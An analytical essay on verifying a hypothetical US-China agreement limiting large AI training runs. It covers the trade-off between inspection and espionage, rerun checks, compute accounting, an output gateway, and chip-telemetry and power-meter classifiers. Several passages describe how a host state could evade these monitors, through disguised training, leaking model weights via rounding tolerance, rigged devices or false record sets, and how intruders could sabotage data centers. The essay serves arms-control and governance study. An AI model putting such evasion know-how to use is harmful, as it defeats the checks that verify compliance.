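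In Iraq they did not. The United States was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that the Central Intelligence Agency penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would call this a leak, a term it uses for any unauthorised access to information, whether or not it becomes public.

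Inspecting Iraq for weapons often meant inspecting sites that Saddam depended on for his survival. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and inspectors could learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and keeping him safe. Iraqi officials obstructed few visits to sites that weren't tied to his security. On captured tapes of their meetings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to a new request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

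Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took its refusals to let inspectors into the palaces as a sign that it still had weapons to hide. They had some reason to, because Iraq had earlier concealed most of its biological weapons programme, which outsiders discovered only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. But a government afraid of assassination would also have kept inspectors out, so the refusals were weaker evidence of hidden weapons than the officials thought.

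Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is doubtful, because UN inspectors returned in November 2002 with wider powers and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, yet the United States still invaded four months later. The evidence is much stronger that espionage, and the fear of it, wrecked the inspections of the 1990s.

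### What an inspector would learn in a data center

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look at how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to see more if the uses look alike, and they will come across more unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used. Daley and the *Manhattan Trap* paper discussed below both draw on this research.

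Daley illustrates this by comparing missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large, stays in one place and is hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Similar problems, along with disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls, helped prevent the Biological Weapons Convention from getting a standing inspection system.

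An AI data center, like a silo, is easy to see from outside because of its size, power supply and cooling. But it can switch between uses, as a fermenter can, and the same chips may train a permitted model in the morning and analyse military intelligence in the afternoon. Daley thinks a monitor might ask for five kinds of information to check that a run stayed below a threshold. Each kind could also reveal things to a rival that have nothing to do with the threshold.

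| What the monitor asks for | How it helps | What a rival could also infer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Limits the FLOP the site could perform | How much computing the country could mobilise in a crisis |
| Connections between chips | Shows whether they could work on one large run | Bottlenecks, and engineering worth copying |
| Records of chip use | Give the FLOP actually used | The timing of experiments and the reliability of the equipment |
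| Network traffic | Helps to separate training from serving customers | Which sites support military or intelligence work |
| The training job itself | Shows what the chips were doing | The laboratory's methods and perhaps the model |

Even a single compute total can reveal more than the host intended. Suppose a laboratory reports a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the monitor also learns from memory use that the model has about 200 billion weights. Total FLOP is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so the monitor can infer that the laboratory used about 50 trillion tokens. A competitor would like to know that, and the agreement doesn't require anyone to disclose it.

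The inspector would also learn where the building is vulnerable. A floor plan that shows how many chips are running also shows which transformer or cooling pump an attacker could destroy to stop them. The trade-off therefore gets worse when the host expects an attack. According to Coe and Vaynman, the nuclear agreement with Iran made a similar compromise by providing for extensive monitoring at reactors and centrifuge plants but not at military bases, where visits might have revealed targets for a later war.

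### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better sensors should let rivals check more while intruding less, and sometimes they have. A missile freeze failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of a similar one in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) to the arrival of good satellite surveillance. Daley accepts that this can happen but thinks AI could also have the opposite effect, because a program that is good at spotting forbidden runs is also good at extracting secrets from harmless records.

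He describes a cycle in which the host fears what a rival could infer, so it supplies less data. The rival becomes less sure of the host's compliance, and politicians who dislike the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks. These checks need more access, which makes the host more afraid of espionage. The rival can also store the records and analyse them years later with better software. Better monitoring technology can therefore reduce the number of arrangements that both sides would accept.

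Whether it does so depends on which grows faster, the ability to detect cheating or the ability to extract secrets. A satellite that can identify a large undeclared cluster reduces the need for visits and requires no cooperation from the host. Software that can reconstruct a laboratory's research plan from its weekly chip records makes the host less willing to hand over those records. Daley shows that the cycle is plausible but does not measure either effect.

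In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest why rivals might accept considerable exposure. They use Coe and Vaynman's trade-off in a critique of the case for a US race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They argue that if such an AI would be powerful enough to give one country military dominance, a race to build it would also risk war, loss of control over the system, and the collapse of democracy in the winning country. Both governments should then prefer mutual restraint to winning the race.

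Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In one illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A government that believes its rival will show restraint with probability q can expect 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, and even very poor verification could provide that much confidence.

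The result changes if winning the race alone is worth 12. Racing is then the better choice for any q, because it has the higher value whether or not the rival shows restraint. The two countries would need monitoring good enough to make a secret race unlikely to succeed, and the trade-off would matter again. Katzke and Futerman's argument holds only if governments share their view of the dangers, as they concede with an example. An American government would be rational to go ahead if it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system but a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if America held back.

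Their argument fits Coe and Vaynman's model fairly well. If an arms race is disastrous for everyone, W, X and Y are all small, so the second condition allows a great deal of openness. Governments that expect to win a race and enjoy the results would assign higher values to W, X and Y.

Katzke and Futerman also think that a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than AI in general. They agree that controls on all AI would probably fail, because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and it will be used everywhere. But a superintelligence project would need the largest data centers, and a country could keep those apart from the computers that run AI for its armed forces. Separating them would reduce what inspectors could see by accident, but it would also leave expensive chips unavailable for other work. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that separation would help much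 less if developers learned to spread large runs over many ordinary sites.

### Showing less to the inspector

Negotiators have found several ways to reduce what an inspector learns. The simplest is managed access, in which the host may hide secrets that have nothing to do with compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present, and it can let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way.

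In a data center, inspectors might count chips and check serial numbers with every screen switched off. Choosing rooms at random keeps the visit short, but the inspectors may miss violations. If five of 100 rooms contain undeclared chips and the inspectors may open ten, they have a 42 per cent chance of finding any. Managed access also can't hide the site's location, size or power supply. And inspectors can't tell directly whether a cover conceals a trade secret or a violation.

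An information barrier lets a machine examine secret information and shows the inspector only the result. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such a device for plutonium from nuclear weapons. A detector's full reading could reveal the design of a warhead component, so the experts put the detector and its computer inside a shielded box. The computer checked whether the object contained enough plutonium of the right kind, and lights on the outside showed pass or fail. A similar device for AI agreements could read a data center's detailed records and report only whether any run exceeded the threshold.

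A single pass-or-fail answer reveals very little, but a series of them can reveal a lot if the inspector chooses the questions. If he can ask whether a run exceeded any size he names, each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, and ten answers can narrow it by a factor of 1,024. The parties would have to fix the question and limit how often the device answers it.

A digital counterpart is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines how far such proofs could extend to computations done by AI. It notes that earlier research found limits on how efficiently anyone can check a computation that queries an outside source of answers, even when there is no secret to protect. A proof also covers only the data that go into it, so a data center that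 keeps two sets of records can produce a valid proof about the false set.

Both sides also have reason to distrust the device. The host may suspect that it stores secrets for the inspector to collect later, and the inspector may suspect that it always shows a pass. Jointly vetted equipment is meant to deal with both suspicions. The parties agree on a simple design, the host builds several copies, and the inspector picks one at random to use and others to take apart. The host keeps the device that was exposed to the secrets.

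Suppose the host builds ten copies of a device, and the inspector uses one and dismantles five. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspector will use it and a 50 per cent chance that he will dismantle it. If the host rigs five, there is a 50 per cent chance that the inspector will use a bad one, but the host will almost certainly get caught, and its chance of cheating successfully falls to about 0.4 per cent. These figures hold only if the inspector can recognise a rigged device. A flaw in the shared design, or a change hidden deep inside a chip, would be in all ten copies, and perhaps only the side that put it there would know about it.

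Daley wants the whole regime to meet a standard he calls filterability. The compliance claim would have to be separable from all other information, and the host would be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that filtering could work across an entire regime against a determined state. Even a perfect filter would control only what the monitor officially reports, and a rival could still combine the pass-or-fail results with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use.

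### What states agree not to obstruct

A state can avoid many of these problems by relying on observation from outside. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia got most of their information about each other's compliance from national technical means, such as satellites. Starting in the 1980s, they added inspections and data exchanges. Their treaties also gave legal protection to monitoring by national technical means.

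Article XII of the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty) contains three rules. Each country may use its national technical means to check compliance, provided it follows generally recognised principles of international law. Neither may interfere with the other's means when they are used in this way. Neither may use deliberate concealment that impedes verification. Article V of the SALT I Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day, contains the same rules.

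Article X of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, repeats them almost unchanged (*New START*, "The World and Japan" Database, 2010).

The treaty also applied the ban on concealment to test ranges, where a country might otherwise hide which missile belonged to which launcher. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States and China have never had a bilateral treaty with such a clause.

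The rules against concealment have limits. The ABM Treaty did not require either country to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already had a roof could keep it. New START, as reproduced in the "The World and Japan" Database, exempted shelters that protect weapons from the weather and covers at missile bases. A similar clause for AI could let data centers keep their ordinary roofs and fences but forbid a new structure meant to hide cooling equipment from satellites, whereas blinding the satellite with a laser would be interference rather than concealment.

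The ABM Treaty also allowed for accidents. Under Article XIII, the two sides could discuss unintended interference in a joint commission, so a country whose satellite lost its view could ask why before assuming the interference was deliberate.

### Is it legal to spy on a rival's computers?

Neither article lists the means it protects, and both require the monitoring government to respect international law. So if a government hacks into a data center to check compliance, the protection depends on whether the hacking is lawful, which is unsettled.

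No general treaty forbids peacetime espionage, although nearly every country punishes foreign spies under its own criminal law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers, concluded that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but that the methods a state uses may. The lawyers disagreed about whether stealing data remotely becomes unlawful if the consequences are serious enough.

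Governments also disagree about when intrusion breaks international law. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Defense Department, argued in 2020 that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves some intrusion into foreign territory or networks. France's defence ministry had taken the stricter position a year earlier that another state's unauthorised entry into French systems may violate French sovereignty.

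The purpose of the spying can matter too. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets through cyber operations to give their companies a commercial advantage. Reading an AI laboratory's records to check a treaty would not break that promise, but passing its training methods to a domestic competitor would. The laboratory could not tell the spy's purpose from the intrusion.

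Declaring hacking a protected means of verification would be an unwise solution. The ban on interference would then make it a violation to remove a spy's software, and the ban on concealment might cover ordinary encryption. No laboratory could protect its models under such rules. Rivals can more easily agree not to interfere with each other's satellites, which take pictures from hundreds of kilometres away and cannot delete data.

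### Access that could watch or disable

The program that assigns jobs to chips in an American data center lists every training run, so it is an excellent place for a Chinese intruder to check compliance. An administrator can also use the program to cancel a run, and so can an intruder who has stolen the administrator's password. Under the definition used here, the intruder's access is espionage while he only watches, and it becomes interference when he changes or stops something.

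The target cannot wait for that moment. It should remove the intruder and close the route he used whatever his purpose was, since this costs little and harms nobody. It is much harder to decide whether to treat the intrusion as preparation for an attack, which could justify a far stronger response. (Some strategists want states to threaten such attacks openly, as a deterrent.)

An intruder's location can suggest whether it is spying or preparing sabotage. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that a Chinese state-backed group, which they call Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of energy, water and transport operators. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those operators, partly because its targets and behavior did not fit ordinary intelligence gathering. China denied involvement. An intruder in a data center's cooling controls would raise the same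 suspicion of sabotage, because the controls contain little information about training but an intruder could use them to shut the building down.

The target can put rough numbers on its suspicion. Suppose that it initially thinks one intrusion in five is preparation for sabotage. It then finds that the intruder had the power to cancel jobs, which it would expect in 80 per cent of sabotage preparations and 30 per cent of spying operations. The probability of sabotage rises to

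(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40 per cent.

Spying is still the more likely explanation. If the intruder was in the cooling controls instead, and the corresponding figures are 60 and 5 per cent, the probability of a plan to do damage is 75 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate why the power to do damage is weak evidence of a plan to do it when spies commonly have that power too.

Rivals could make it easier to tell spying from sabotage by agreeing that certain systems, such as cooling and power controls, are off limits even to spies. Neither side could verify that the other was keeping this promise. But a government that only wanted information would have more reason to stay out of those systems, so an intruder found there would more likely be a saboteur. Such an agreement is harder to make for the program that assigns computing jobs, because both spies and saboteurs have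 good reason to enter it. The spying government also cannot easily reassure its target, because proving that it could read the records but not change them would mean revealing how it got in.

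## Checking how declared computing is used

Inspectors with access to a rival's data center need to establish that the operator has described its reported jobs accurately and that those jobs account for everything the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, organises the whole problem around these two tasks.

Suppose the reference agreement sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company reports a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ that really took 2 × 10²⁵, inspectors can find out by examining that job. But if the company also trained another model in the same building without mentioning it, they have to notice that some of the building's computing is missing from the records. (Data centers that nobody has reported are a separate problem, because no device in a known building can detect them.)

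The RAND paper proposes six layers of verification. One is security features built into the chips. Two are devices that inspectors attach from outside: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

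Each layer, if fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own. If a violation had a 50 per cent chance of getting past each layer, and the layers failed independently, only about 1.6 per cent of violations would get past all six. But the technical layers share some parts. Taps and sensors both need a cluster of trusted computers to analyse or repeat the operator's work, so a flaw in that cluster could weaken both layers at once.

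### Rerunning parts of a declared job

Later work still draws on a method for checking training runs that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep records of how each training run produced its weights, and inspectors would match the snapshots to the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unreported stock.

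A check based on records and reruns has four steps:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights, together with the data, code and settings that lead from one saved set to the next. The saved sets are called checkpoints.
2. The developer immediately sends the inspector a hash of each record. The hash commits the developer to the record without disclosing it.
3. The inspector picks some stretches of the run at random.
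4. A trusted cluster, which both sides have examined and locked away, loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen stretch, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The developer has to hand over the hashes before the inspector chooses which stretches to check. Otherwise it could prepare honest records for those stretches and invent the rest.

Random choice also makes the check affordable. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

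1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 10 per cent of the records are false, checking 30 at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If only one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give the same chance, however many records there are, according to calculations by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

The run of 10²⁵ FLOP that occupies 10,000 H100s for 29 days can be divided into 1,000 stretches of about 42 minutes each. Repeating 30 of them takes 3 per cent of the original compute. A trusted cluster of 300 H100s would need about 23 hours for each stretch and 29 days for all 30, which is as long as the original run. If the inspector started only after the run ended, the result would come a month after the model was finished. The trusted cluster therefore has to repeat stretches while the developer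 is still training, and a faster result requires more trusted chips.

Rounding complicates the comparison in the last step. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two runs of the same job may therefore differ in the last digits even if nobody cheats, and an inspector who allows small differences may also miss a small amount of cheating. But Cankaya and colleagues point out that inference can already be repeated exactly if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that does this for a large model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

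Another problem the RAND paper lists as unsolved is how to recognise code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial rerun. The trusted cluster would also handle the developer's weights and training data, so it would need an information barrier at least as good as the one for the warhead detector. Even a perfect rerun would confirm only the jobs on the developer's list.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

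Inspectors can check whether the list is complete by comparing it with what the chips could have done. This method, called compute accounting, is like checking a warehouse's sales records against its stock.

Suppose a data center has 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. The operator reports that 60,000 chips spent the whole month on a training job (43.2 million hours), 30,000 served customers (21.6 million), and 5,000 were idle or under repair (3.6 million). These add up to 68.4 million hours, which leaves 3.6 million unaccounted for. That is equivalent to 5,000 chips working all month, enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

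Even if all the chips' hours are accounted for, some of the computing may not be, because a chip can do more or less work in an hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, the whole data center performs about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, so a 10 per cent error in the accounts is as large as a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector would miss this run if they believed the chips had run at 40 per cent utilisation when they had run at 44 per cent. Honest operators' utilisation can easily vary by this much, depending on the model, the software and how often equipment fails.

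The permitted percentage error also shrinks as data centers grow. To exclude a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the accounts have to be accurate to within 10 per cent for 100,000 H100s and 1 per cent for a million. An error spread over many chips matters less if the operator can't combine the leftover capacity into one run. However, Harack and colleagues assume that developers may learn to combine capacity in roughly this way across many small data centers. Doing so within one building should be easier.

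### Recording what enters and leaves the building

An inspector might not need to measure every calculation if nobody could get the results of a secret one out of the data center. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway based on this idea. All data entering or leaving would pass through the gateway, which would calculate hashes of the traffic and send only these to the inspector. The operator would store the traffic itself.

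Later, the inspector would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to deliver the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would check that the data produced those hashes, then rerun the declared jobs to see whether they gave the same outputs. If someone had sent a 200-gigabyte model out through the gateway, the operator would have to explain traffic that no declared job could have produced.

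Neither side would trust a gateway built by the other, so the design uses optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that send a copy of the light in a fibre down a second path. The operator receives a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so it can recalculate the hashes and check that nothing else is leaving. The inspector uses splitters to check that the operator's equipment has not altered the hashes. No processor in the gateway has to be trusted by both sides, and a splitter has no software that someone could secretly change.

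The gateway also has to remove places where an operator could hide messages. Internet traffic carries some numbers that computers normally choose at random, and the gateway replaces them. Either side could use the replacements to send messages if it chose them alone, so the two sides generate them jointly. Each picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. As long as one side chose at random, the other can't control the result. The gateway also releases traffic on a fixed schedule, so that its timing carries very little information.

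The designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus fairly inexpensive parts. They think the design could work for clusters of more than 100,000 chips, but they have not tested it on hardware. The design also depends on guards and sensors to ensure that data can leave only through the gateway, since someone could otherwise carry it out on a portable drive.

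The rounding problem also creates a way to leak data. Because inspectors have to tolerate small differences between an AI's original outputs and the rerun, those outputs could conceal up to about 0.1 bits of other data per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips could produce 400 million tokens a second, so in the worst case it could leak 40 megabits per second. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take less than three days, and the 200-gigabyte model would take about 11 hours. If developers made their outputs exactly repeatable, most of this leak would disappear and reruns would become more reliable.

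The gateway fits the reference agreement imperfectly, because that agreement treats an undeclared run as a violation even if the model never leaves the building. An operator could also use a secret model inside the data center for research and send out only a short conclusion, which would be very hard to spot in the traffic. Taps on the links between chips would provide more direct evidence, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, engineers could add some of these taps to existing machines, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

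### Evidence from inside the chip

A chip could also report on its own work. Some chips already have the necessary features, which manufacturers added for cybersecurity. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software carries a valid digital signature. The chip can then use a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about which program is running, and an inspector can check the signature without seeing the program's data. Chips could keep signed logs of their activity in the same way, which would probably leave less room for error than monitoring with any external device.

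Rivals would distrust such a chip, as they would an information barrier, because it might leak secrets or report false results. The operator also physically holds the chips and has plenty of time to attack them. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which Cankaya and colleagues cite, found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can repair a hidden flaw in the silicon after the chip leaves the factory, so insecure chips might have to be replaced.

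Ordinary chips already measure their own temperature, power use and memory use, and these readings reveal a great deal about what the chips are doing. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine such readings once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. They did 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a program that learns categories from examples, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It wrongly flagged as training 3.06 per cent of the recordings that contained none.

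They also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. On average, it identified 95.2 per cent of disguises of a kind it had not encountered before. That fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the person designing the disguise had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of training that used several chips at once, which is encouraging because any run near the threshold would need thousands of chips.

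A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent is high for a large data center. If inspectors checked 100,000 chips once each, and all were being used as declared, they would get about 3,000 false alarms. They could reduce that number by combining readings from many chips over several hours, as long as the same legitimate job didn't keep triggering false alarms.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment used truthful readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds against an operator who owns the chips only if the chip's hardware prevents the operator from altering the readings, signs them before they are sent to the inspector, and protects the monitoring software from being replaced. Nobody has yet built all three protections into AI chips, so a rival could make its chips report whatever it wanted.

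### Measuring current from outside

An inspector can avoid trusting the chip by measuring the electricity it uses. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100, and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work. The recordings covered 17 openly available models, each running inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip.

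The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55 per cent of the time. Training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the weights, because the chip spends much of that time waiting for memory and the current briefly dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces in which they had disguised training in four ways. For three of the disguises, the classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the training, even though it had been built without examples of that disguise. For the fourth, it detected only 48 to 88 per cent. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in current raised this to at least 98 per cent. They set the rule to cause no additional false alarms on their undisguised recordings, so it might not do as well on new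 ones.

The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which the slowdown was reported. At those speeds, the 29-day run would take between 40 and 94 days. Even a successful disguise would therefore give inspectors more time to find other evidence.

These classifiers have to learn what training looks like, including disguised training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead tried recording only the work that the operator has declared and raising an alarm when the current looks different. The test used one H200, a small language model with 168 million weights and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.

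On the main test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during the 28 minutes the chip spent generating answers, but that test was too short to rule out a rate of about six an hour.

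The method depends completely on the original recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm almost every time the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. But some faulty sets of recordings made it miss every hidden episode while raising no false alarms. Inspectors therefore need to supervise the recording themselves and regularly test the monitor with known training. They also need more than one visit, because recordings from a single day led the monitor to flag 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

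An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Hidden training could trigger it, but so could a new version of the operator's software.

### One meter for the whole building

Metering the building's main power supply would be simpler than putting a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied this approach with computer simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The building's power use rises and falls with each cycle, whereas inference produces no such regular pattern.

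The rhythm drifts as equipment warms up or slows down, so a program that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar that follows a slowly changing tone. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, and it gave false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate a single meter would give about three false alarms daily.

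They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but the program still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day, even with a much stricter limit on false alarms. In small experiments, training hidden this well needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

All of these power traces came from a model of a data center, so the figures are promising but don't show how well the approach would work in a real one. Other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm can trigger a false detection, and power equipment between the chips and the meter can smooth the signal. The simulations don't cover cases where the signal is completely smoothed or where the training method lacks a regular rhythm.

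### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

The accounts require measuring how much computing took place, which is a different task from recognising training. It is hard to work out the number of operations from the total energy used, because the energy per operation varies widely. In a companion study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. It ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on how precisely the chip stored its numbers.

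If the inspector knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The inspector still has to allow for the higher figure, even if the work really used the lower one, and the difference could have paid for hidden work. As a share of what the chip could do at full speed with 16-bit numbers, the hidden work that the meter can't rule out is at most

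h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26.

Here h is the share of full capacity that the declared work used, 0.51 picojoules is the lowest plausible energy for a hidden operation, and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses apart from its calculations. More declared work makes hidden work easier to conceal but leaves less time for it. The worst case for the inspector is h = 0.42, where the formula gives 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast.

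This figure is a cautious upper limit that perhaps no real job could reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also produced pairs of real runs that used equal energy, one with no hidden work and the other with hidden work worth as much as 41 per cent of full capacity. A power meter alone therefore can't confirm that all the computing was declared.

The table shows that the limit falls a great deal as the inspector learns or assumes more. The last column applies the same shares to 100,000 H100s running for 30 days, whose full capacity is about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody has measured whether H100s behave like the A100 in this respect, so the column is only a rough guide.

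| What the inspector knows or assumes, cumulatively | Hidden work not ruled out, as a share of full capacity | On 100,000 H100s in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads measured in the laboratory | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
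| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Even in the best case, a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP would still be possible. The best case also depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which inspectors currently have no practical way to check from outside. Without it, rerunning the declared work only lowers the limit to about 1.

Rahman and Tajdari are more optimistic about energy. They argue that an operator can't make training look like inference forever, because training on a token takes three times as much computation as merely processing it. That is a good reason to expect training to leave some trace, but the threefold difference is much less conclusive if an inspector doesn't know the energy per operation to within a factor of two.

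### From one chip to a rival's data center

The experiments with probes each used a single chip, and the experimenters knew what the chip was doing. A large data center has tens of thousands of chips, runs many models, and uses software that changes every week. Each new kind of declared work would need new recordings. If each of 100,000 chips produced false alarms at the rate in Kimpson's test, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour, and no secretariat could investigate them individually.

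Gargiulo and Kulp also used small models, with up to 21 billion weights, because a full training step had to fit on one chip. A frontier model is spread over thousands of chips that spend part of their time waiting for each other, so each chip's current may look quite different. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that this difference could make training easier to recognise, but they tested at most eight chips in one machine.

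A large forbidden training run also gives inspectors many chances to catch it. Suppose a monitor has a 48 per cent chance of recognising hidden training in one recording. If the chances were independent, ten recordings would give it a 99.9 per cent chance of recognising the training at least once. But a disguise that works in one recording will often work in the next for the same reason, so the real improvement would be smaller.

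The biggest difference is that a rival government would try to evade detection. It could spend years studying the inspectors' equipment and employ far more people than the research teams did. None of the experiments tested a well-funded state that owned the building, so their accuracy figures are not the probability of catching one. In the deterrence calculation, p is the chance of catching an operator using the best available disguise, which could be much lower than 97 per cent.

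### What inspectors could use now

If the United States and China signed the reference agreement tomorrow, inspectors could count chips, check serial numbers and meter each building's power. Developers could immediately start giving inspectors hashes of their training records, even before a trusted cluster existed to check them, because the hashes would prevent anyone from secretly rewriting the records later. The layers that depend on people also need relatively little preparation. These measures would complicate a large deception, though a determined state could probably still get away with one.

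Stronger checks need equipment that does not yet exist in a form both governments would trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for small trusted clusters, tamper-proof enclosures, suitable taps and sensors, and better predictions of how much computing a job should require. It judges that operators will probably be able to get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on these problems. It recommends running pilot projects with companies and having independent experts try to defeat the equipment. A pilot inside one country would be a sensible start, because a company that found a flaw would have less to fear from disclosing it.

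The gateway is probably the easiest of the new devices to try, because a demonstration needs only a server, the gateway and another server to check the results. New security features in chips will take longer. Manufacturers have to design and produce them, and then operators have to replace enough of their existing chips for the features to matter.

### Devices that can switch chips off

The equipment that checks a chip's work could also be built to stop that work. For instance, a chip might run large jobs only with a valid digital licence. Rahman and Tajdari mention that a classifier could be connected to hardware that automatically limits forbidden work. At their false-alarm rate, such a system could slow about 3,000 of 100,000 chips running only permitted work.

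Deliberate misuse is a greater danger. If Washington alone held the key, it could shut down Chinese data centers during a crisis over Taiwan, whether or not China had broken the agreement. A criminal who stole the key could also shut them down. Beijing would have good reason to see the inspection equipment as a weapon on its own territory. The RAND paper therefore urges caution with verification mechanisms that can also be used for enforcement, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

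Cryptography can make this a technical requirement as well as a legal one. The two governments could divide a key into five parts, keep one each and give three to other countries, with any three parts needed to issue a stop order. Neither government could then issue an order alone, or block one alone as it could if both had to agree. But either government could issue an order against the other with the help of two friendly countries, so choosing the countries would itself require difficult negotiation.

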